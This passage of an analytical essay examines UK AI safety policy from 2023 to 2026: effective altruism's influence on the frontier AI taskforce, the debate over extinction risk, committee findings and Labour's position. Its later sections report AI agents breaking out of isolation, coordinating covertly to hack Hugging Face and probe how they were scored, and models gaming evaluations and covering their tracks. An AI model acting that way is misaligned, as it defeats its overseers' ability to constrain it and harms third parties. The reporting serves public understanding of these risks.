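| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and head of a medical body | None |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security | None |

The Citizens identified only one of the seven board members as an effective altruist. Three were security officials, whose work would lead them to focus on biological and cyber attacks regardless of effective altruism. Hogarth's claim that the board had "diverse expertise" was fair with respect to AI research and national security. But nobody on it specialised in discrimination, employment or civil liberties, so critics had good reason to call it narrow. It is harder to blame effective altruism for this gap, since a board of only security officials and computer scientists would have had it too.

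Bengio held similar views about extreme risks, and his career did not depend on the movement. He had some connection to it, because Krueger had helped secure a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. But Google had provided Mila with $10 million since 2016, according to The Citizens' own figures. If Mila's funding determined Bengio's opinions, Google should have had more influence, yet in March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

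The timing also weakens the charge. Sunak's tone changed in May, and ministers had chosen their general direction before officials named Christiano and Krueger in September. Officials may have consulted the two men informally before then, and the two could have affected which dangers the taskforce studied. But it is at least as likely that ministers hired them because of the agenda as that the two researchers created it.

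Effective altruists' influence on the summit itself is also uncertain. GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* reports widespread discussion of whether Britain was leaning too far towards them, but adds that the programme gave "a lot of room for discussions" in practice.

### Who paid for the experts

A better argument starts from the shortage of experts. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to work there. Eleven weeks later the taskforce claimed that its team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. Its recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

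A government that recruits this quickly has to hire existing experts, and Open Philanthropy and its allies had openly spent years helping to train them. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says it paid for Krueger's computers partly because a professor with a safety laboratory could provide "a steady pipeline of new safety researchers". Open Philanthropy funded doctoral students in AI, including one in Krueger's group. It also records giving £809,000 to a summer fellowship in Cambridge for research on AI risk. In 2025 it gave £817,200 to a programme that trains engineers for alignment jobs.

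According to this argument, a private foundation's priorities would already have determined which experts were available, even if ministers followed every rule on appointments, the experts gave their honest opinions, and nobody gave or took instructions. Taillandier and colleagues describe effective altruists as trying to "reshape whole fields of expertise", though they note that philanthropists have long done this. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied how AI safety researchers build a community through online forums, career advice and prizes. In a summary published by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, they argue that its members are now spread so widely across industry, universities and policy organisations that they are sure to keep having a say.

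Money from the same sources had reached British politics before Sunak took up the risk of extinction. Tiratelli reported in April 2023 that a parliamentary group on future generations had received £242,000 from prominent supporters of effective altruism, including Moskovitz. A Cabinet Office source told him of a "revolving door" between the civil service and research centres that the movement funded. Tiratelli's evidence fits the dates better than anything in The Citizens' report, though the revolving-door claim comes from one anonymous official. Tiratelli, a sociologist, has given away a tenth of his own income since 2014, which makes him hard to dismiss as an enemy of the movement. Labour for the Long Term, a group that had paid for an adviser to the Labour politician Wes Streeting, told him that it did not align itself with effective altruism or longtermism.

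This argument has limits too. The taskforce named its researchers' former employers but did not say how many came from each, so outsiders cannot tell how many owed their careers to the movement. The employers included DeepMind and Microsoft, which did not need philanthropists to train their staff. The Citizens also did not mention two of the taskforce's partners that had other interests: Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which lent its two founders to help design tests of models' effects on society.

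Britain also had many researchers with expertise on bias and automated decisions. Ministers could have hired them, but instead disbanded a board of advisers on data ethics in September 2023. A shortage of experts explains whom the taskforce recruited once it had decided to study extreme risks, but does little to explain why the government gave less attention to problems for which it already had experts.

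Other funders bear much of the responsibility for the shortage. Universities and governments could have paid for research on extreme risks but mostly left it to Open Philanthropy, so the field came to rely on its own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building outside it, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The obvious loss for a minister is a ready supply of informed people who disagree.

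### Effective altruists and the AI companies

The Citizens treated company influence and effective altruism as nearly the same thing, describing "Big Tech bigwigs" as the people driving the movement. The two are connected. Open Philanthropy's $30 million helped OpenAI in its early years, and Forlini writes that many effective altruists have gone to work at the leading AI companies, drawn by both the benefits and the dangers they expect from AI. The Citizens also found that DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had put money into Entrepreneur First, a connection missing from Clifford's official declaration of interests.

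The two accusations still require different evidence. A company that talks about extinction to avoid scrutiny need not believe in the risk, and would be alarmed if ministers acted on it. Committed effective altruists do believe in it, and some want governments to slow AI down. Britain's 2023 policy looks strange if effective altruists shaped it, because it produced a summit and a testing body but no law and no power to stop a dangerous model. Those who saw testing as a first step may have been pleased, but those who wanted a slowdown got much less of what they wanted than the companies did.

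*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that activists who feared smarter-than-human AI, many of them effective altruists, had only accelerated its development. Gebru's complaint about a race was similar. If these critics are right, the movement served the companies' interests without intending to, and The Citizens was wrong about its motives but partly right about the result.

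By 2026 critics were attacking effective altruism from opposing sides. Forlini reports that in September the American Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Other officials in the Trump administration attacked the movement as a danger to American power. Two months later Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complained that the movement was too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. In the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, one of the taskforce's first partners, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction. The people whom critics grouped together in 2023 evidently did not all want the same thing.

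Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself imposed the extinction story. This simpler explanation leaves out the years when academics and charities told that story to a much smaller audience.

The movement's own replies have mostly come from America. In 2025 David Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused Open Philanthropy of spending "propaganda money" on a global campaign about "Godlike" AI. Writing in Fortune, Roytburg (2025) quotes the foundation as saying that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. He also quotes a defender who laughed at the accusation that effective altruism was a cult. If it were a cult that saved 50,000 lives a year, the defender said, "that would be some cult". Neither reply addresses who trained the government's experts.

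Some effective altruists have moved closer to the critics' concerns. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges the movement to look beyond traditional AI safety to subjects such as AI persuasion and the concentration of power, Whittaker's chief worry in 2023.

### AlgorithmWatch's more careful version

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, made a criticism that relies less on personal connections. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention and that future people matter, but objects to the reasoning that some effective altruists and longtermists have built on those beliefs.

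Critics make three main philosophical objections. The first is that much talk of superintelligence treats its arrival as inevitable, so governments ask how to control it rather than whether anyone should build it. The second is that calculations about vast numbers of future people give a false impression of precision. The third is that making the prevention of extinction the priority looks neutral, because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but the calculations leave little room for rights and dignity, which are hard to count.

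Loi and colleagues also argue that human rights violations could lead to disaster by eroding democracy. A weakened democracy could fail to cooperate with others, which could leave the world unable to deal with an existential threat. This scenario would give even a convinced longtermist a reason to care about a biased benefits system. Loi and colleagues think it is about as plausible as a misaligned AI but gets far less attention because it is harder to model. They concede that it would take research to show how common this bias against hard-to-model risks is.

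The claim that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method is too strong. An effective altruist who doubts the "magic numbers" can keep the method and fund malaria nets, as Open Philanthropy does on a large scale. The criticism also applies more to longtermist philosophers than to Sunak, whose case for preparing for unlikely dangers holds even counting only the eight billion people alive today.

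The paper is more cautious about influence than The Citizens but has some of the same difficulties. Loi and colleagues argue that distant risks suit AI companies because they do not threaten present profits. They reason that profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it destroys humanity. This overlooks the possibility that a government could take the danger seriously enough to delay a profitable model. Their most specific example of access comes from the US, where an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The placement was a clear route for influence, but they do not show what Katz advised or whether Heinrich followed it.

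Loi and colleagues cite the Alignment Project, a research fund that the AI Security Institute launched with international partners in July 2025, as a British example of fear of superintelligence directing funding. But Labour was in power by then, two years after The Citizens' investigation, so the government's interest in the subject did not depend on who had sat on Sunak's advisory board. Loi and colleagues also object that estimates of the risk come from polls of experts about an event without precedent, an objection that would apply regardless of who had funded the experts.

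## The objection that the risk was too speculative to lead policy

The complaint that Loi and colleagues made about polling experts on an event without precedent was already common in 2023. Critics then often called the danger of extinction "speculative", a word that covered at least three different claims:

- AI could not cause human extinction.
- It might, but the danger was too unlikely or too distant to matter yet.
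- Whatever the size of the danger, the evidence was too poor to guide policy.

A person could think extinction quite plausible and still say that no government should build a programme around a probability nobody knows. If an AI system escaped its makers' control, that would prove wrong anyone who had called such an escape impossible, but it would not answer this objection, because it would not show how likely extinction was.

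### Impossible, distant or unproven

BCS, the professional body formerly called the British Computer Society, came closest to calling the danger impossible. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, it invited people to sign an open letter that began "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". More than 1,370 people had signed by the time BCS announced the result, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Polly Curtis, who ran the think tank Demos. Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, said the signatories did not expect AI to "grow up like The Terminator".

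The denial is less firm than it looks, because in the same sentence the signatories wrote that AI would be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". They did not explain what would happen if people got those decisions wrong, or why extinction could be ruled out. The letter, which came from a professional body, mostly called for professional standards and a code of conduct.

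In a comment for the University of Oxford, Heloise Stevance, a research fellow there, said she was disappointed that talks at the summit had dwelt on AI sentience and self-replication, which she called "closer to sci-fi than real life". Sentience is irrelevant to the risk, because software can do damage without feeling anything. Self-replication fits her criticism less well, since one of the taskforce's partners was already testing models for it.

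Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister, argued that the danger was a long way off. The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023) quotes him telling BBC radio in July that many existential warnings concerned "models that don't currently exist". He said the models Meta was giving away were "quite stupid" in many ways. By the time of the summit, he was comparing the alarm to moral panics about radio, the bicycle and video games. Fortune (2023) reported that he also recalled predictions from ten years earlier that automation would soon leave no truck drivers, whereas America now had a shortage of them.

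Clegg was right about the models of July 2023, and his example of truck drivers is a fair warning about confident timetables. But all his examples are false alarms. Someone could support the opposite conclusion with warnings that proved justified, such as the engineers' fears about *Challenger*.

Phil Blunsom, an Oxford computer science professor and chief scientist at Cohere, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 19 September 2023 that he did not see "a strong existential risk from large language models" that called for a national response like those to nuclear proliferation and climate change. At the same hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, largely agreed about the models of the day. He thought they were a piece of the puzzle, and that the biggest missing piece was the ability to make and carry out long-term plans in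 the real world.

Russell illustrated the gap with AlphaGo, which beats humans at the board game Go by looking 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot has to send its motors a command every millisecond, so a plan of 70 steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. People get around this by first deciding on something large, such as attending a committee meeting, and working out the smaller steps as they go. Russell said AI that could do the same would be far more useful and far more dangerous, so unlike Clegg, he had named a specific ability that people could watch for. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to prepare. He was more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20.

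Other academics questioned the basis for policy more than the size of the danger. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out that researchers had spent a decade developing technical and policy solutions to the risks of existing AI, and he thought the summit was ignoring that work by concentrating on frontier AI. His colleague John Tasioulas called the existential framing "unduly restrictive if not also deeply misleading". Peta Masters of King's College London accused developers of exaggerating their products' abilities and dangers, and named misinformation as the biggest current threat.

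### Sunak's argument from expected harm

Sunak (2023) answered this objection in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October. He placed the loss of human control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", said that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over it, and acknowledged that "some experts think it will never happen at all". But he said that the consequences "would be incredibly serious" if such risks did materialise, and that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were giving the warning themselves.

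His appeal to the developers depends on their knowledge and honesty, and critics already doubted their motives. The rest of his argument is based on expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI will kill everyone. Britain has about 68 million people, so the expected number of British deaths is 6,800. A 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected number of 100. On these invented figures, extinction deserves more concern than the accident even though it is a thousand times less likely.

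That alone does not justify spending money on the risk, because the spending must also reduce it. Suppose the taskforce's £100 million cut the risk by one hundredth of its starting level. The table shows how much the result depends on that starting level.

| Assumed chance of extinction | Expected British deaths | Expected deaths avoided | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 680,000 | 6,800 | About £15,000 |
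| 1 in 10,000 | 6,800 | 68 | About £1.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 68 | 0.68 | About £150 million |

The taskforce is a bargain if the top row is right and a terrible waste of money if the bottom row is, but nobody can show which is right because there is no record of past extinctions from which to estimate a frequency. The assumed one-hundredth cut in risk is also a guess. The method is not specific to AI either, since even a tiny probability produces a large expected harm if the imagined disaster is large enough.

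This is a serious objection to treating expected harm as a measurement. It is a weaker objection to Sunak's proposals for an institute to test models and an international panel, inspired by the one on climate change, to report on the science. If a probability is unknown and might be large, it makes sense to pay for better information. Justifying a ban or a long pause in development would require a much firmer estimate.

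Russell suggested a way for the government to act without estimating the risk itself. He told the Lords that a nuclear regulator requires the company to show that serious failures will be extremely rare, and refuses permission if the company can't. He wanted AI developers to bear the same burden of proof, and doubted that they could guarantee even that their systems would not copy themselves. However, if he was right about what developers could prove, this requirement would have kept their most advanced models off the market.

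Expected harm does not justify delaying laws on ordinary risks because extreme ones are uncertain. Sunak asked how the government could legislate for something it did not yet fully understand. Mercedes Bunz of King's found this "interesting" from a government that was already testing such "unfamiliar" technologies on citizens, for example in policing. A minister could reasonably reply that laws on frontier models and facial recognition need different kinds of knowledge, but if so, ignorance about frontier models was no reason to delay the law on facial recognition.

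### The Commons committee's twelve challenges

MPs had considered the risk before Sunak's speech. In August 2023 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, which set out twelve challenges for the government. The committee listed bias first and existential risk last, but wanted ministers to address all of them.

Its pages on existential risk mostly report other people's opinions. Clifford had said in June that within two years models could pose "very dangerous threats" that might kill "many humans, not all humans". Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, warned that a focus on human-level AI "takes the oxygen out of the room". Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, suggested that something that sounds like bad science fiction may be bad science fiction.

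Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, believed the existential risk from AI could be real and thought nuclear arms control might be a model for managing it. His co-researcher Michael Cohen asked MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would in fact kill everyone. He said countries would not race to reach the button if they all understood what it did. The committee noted that it would be very difficult to get countries to share that understanding and accept inspections.

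The MPs did not try to judge who was right. They wrote that if a major threat to human life was a possibility, "governance needs to provide protections for national security". This is close to Sunak's reasoning and has the same weakness, because a government cannot decide how much protection to provide if it knows only that a threat is possible.

### The Lords committee's estimates

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee tried to judge how likely the dangers were and how soon they might arrive. Its report *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, measured security risks on the scale in the government's National Risk Register and treated existential risk separately.

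| Type of risk | Scale | The committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term security risks, such as cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation | Minor to moderate, which means up to 200 deaths | The most immediate over the next three years |
| Catastrophic risk, such as a biological attack or a failure of critical infrastructure | More than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage | Not likely within three years, but not ruled out |
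| Existential risk | Comparable to disasters that would kill billions | "Almost certain" not to occur within three years and "highly likely" not to within ten |

The peers wanted ministers to move quickly on the near-term risks. They thought language models would at first make existing crimes easier, possibly much easier, rather than create new ones. Lyric Jain, who ran a company that counters disinformation, estimated that Russia's campaign during the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that private individuals could now produce similar material for $1,000. The peers also discussed bias at length. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarises their conclusion that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of safety and should do more to promote AI's opportunities.

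However, the peers still wanted the government to pay attention to catastrophic risks. They cited evidence that language models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and explain how to engineer them, although an attacker would still need some expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told them that the warning signs of a pandemic were well understood but that there was no agreed equivalent for an AI catastrophe. The committee called this a "blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how such a catastrophe could happen and what signs might precede it.

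The peers' confidence about extinction is harder to justify. They cited surveys that gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and Russell had refused to promise even 20 years. The committee called it "highly likely" that there would be no existential disaster within a decade. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of roughly 80% to 90%, which would leave at least a one in ten chance of disaster. The committee can't have meant that, because it also called the chance "remote". It was reasonable for the peers to form a view from conflicting testimony, but they had no better way than Sunak of finding the probability.

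The committee also hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as understanding grew. Lord Strasburger objected when the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024. In his speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, he complained that existential risk got seven of the report's 259 paragraphs and that the committee was relying on hope. He pointed out that people insure their homes against fires they do not expect. That is a good reason to spend some money on the risk, but insurers can price fire cover because they know roughly how often houses burn down, and there is no comparable record for existential AI risk.

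### "Two sides of the same coin"

Michelle Donelan appeared before the same committee on 6 February 2024, four days after it published its report. Her department had already rejected the findings in a statement. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, suggested that the government had moved from promoting AI in the March 2023 white paper to concentrating on safety by the autumn.

Donelan disagreed. She called safety and opportunity "two sides of the same coin" because people would not adopt a technology that frightened them, and she saw the public turning away from AI as one of its biggest risks. She blamed the apocalyptic tone on media coverage, saying that catastrophe made for "clickbait headlines". She also listed spending on AI in health and education.

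This was a fair answer to Stowell's question about safety and innovation, but it did not settle which dangers should come first, as Baroness Harding soon pointed out. She said witnesses had repeatedly told the committee to take near-term harms to society more seriously, and she asked which risks the AI Safety Institute should act on now and which were matters for research that might affect people in 50 years.

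Donelan replied, "I think that is the wrong positioning." She said nobody knew when the risks would arrive, and some might be a year or even two months away because new models were coming. She said it would be "irresponsible" to choose one category of risk over the others, and that the government had to prioritise them all.

Her point about timing was sound, and stronger than Sunak's argument because it did not depend on extinction being unlikely. But a government that prioritises everything still has to divide its money. When Harding asked whether the agencies dealing with near-term harms had received bigger budgets, Donelan cited £10 million to help regulators with skills and support. Harding said that "sounded like no, they do not have more money", and Donelan replied that many regulators had also had recent budget settlements. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral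 evidence* (2024) also records Stowell's complaint that the committee had asked how the government was resourcing its work on near-term risks and had received no further information. The institute, by comparison, had £100 million for that financial year.

### What researchers knew by early 2026

In his October speech, Sunak had proposed an international panel to report on the science of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second full report to come out of that idea. It is hard to dismiss as the work of one camp, because the people credited include not only Hinton and Russell but also Arvind Narayanan, who had questioned how urgent the risk of extinction was in 2023, and Marietje Schaake, who signed the civil society statement at Bletchley.

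More than 100 experts worked on the second International AI Safety Report, and they still called AI's overall course "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). They found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, and some found loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

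More than two years of organised research had not produced the missing probability. Researchers had identified some of the steps by which people might lose control, and testers could look for these. But testers might not detect them, because results are less reliable when a model behaves differently after it detects a test.

In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that the AI Security Institute had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over 18 months and thought further growth almost certain. Lord Hunt, who had raised the subject, quoted the institute's warning that a worst case could bring "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced systems. The warning, as quoted, included no estimate of how likely that outcome was.

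### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents (AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves), the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), two staff from METR, the independent testing group known in 2023 as ARC Evals, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

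OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they communicated on an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate an attack over several days. Roughly 700 agents were involved, according to InfoQ. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and hacked companies.

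The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, assessed the incident that September. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents for a time. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two explanations of what went wrong. The more comfortable one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The other is that the way companies now train agents can give them aims nobody intended, and that such agents may cover their tracks and disregard safety rules they understand. Better security would fix the first problem, but it might not hold against agents that can understand the safeguards and plan around them.

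The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. Sunak had made much the same point with far less evidence.

### Which claims of 2023 survived

Critics can no longer reasonably dismiss AI that escapes its makers' control as science fiction, because the agents evaded their isolation and cooperated towards an end that OpenAI had not intended. This does not bear out every scenario Stevance had in mind, since explaining what happened does not require supposing that the agents were sentient.

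Clegg's description of the 2023 models remains accurate, but it held up as a reason to leave the problem until later for about three years. The ability Russell said was missing, planning in the real world, has also at least partly arrived, since an attack coordinated over several days requires some of it. That is sooner than he expected and closer to the five years that some of his colleagues feared.

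Extinction is still a forecast. The incident makes it much more plausible that AI could outpace the safeguards against it, which is one of the Government Office for Science's conditions for an existential threat. But Hugging Face is not a power grid or an arsenal, and people stopped the agents. Nobody can work out from the incident how likely extinction is. The signatories of the BCS letter could therefore still argue that AI is not an existential threat, though they would now have to explain why failures of control will always stay small enough to correct.

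The Lords committee judged that no existential disaster would occur within three years. That period ends in two months, and the judgement will probably prove correct. The committee also hoped that concern about existential risk would decline, but so far it has not.

Mittelstadt's complaint still holds almost entirely. Researchers knew in 2023 how to test software for bias and what to do about some of it, and nothing that happened at Hugging Face makes that work less useful. He and others were also right that ministers had little direct evidence about extreme risks at the time. Later evidence makes Sunak's decision to pay for testing look wise, but it was a bet made for reasons the government could not yet demonstrate, and it would have looked much worse if AI had stopped improving in 2024.

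### The Labour government's position

Labour ministers have neither dismissed nor endorsed warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. When Lord Hunt asked about it on 26 January 2026, the minister replied that experts still disagreed about how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it. The minister said the government would "remain vigilant" and rely on the AI Security Institute to identify emerging risks. Hunt, who was not reassured, cited the head of MI5's warning about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" and urged ministers to discuss safety controls with other countries.

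A Liberal Democrat peer reminded the minister that Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months after the election, the government had not published a consultation. The minister would not speculate about future legislation. Another peer wanted a commission like the one on embryology that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the 1980s, which considered the ethics long before much of the science was possible. He worried that the institute was studying what AI does and neglecting what it should do. The minister responded by praising the institute's research and its work with other bodies, according to Westminster Brief.

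She also said the government believed that the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated "at the point of use". That suits a benefits model or a hiring tool, which does harm when an organisation uses it on someone. But the Hugging Face agents did harm six months later, while their developer was still testing them. Robert Trager of Oxford had credited the Bletchley summit with recognising that governments needed to monitor AI during development as well as after release. Britain still had no law requiring such monitoring. In early December 2026 the institute was warning policymakers that monitoring was advancing too slowly to keep up with the models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news digest.
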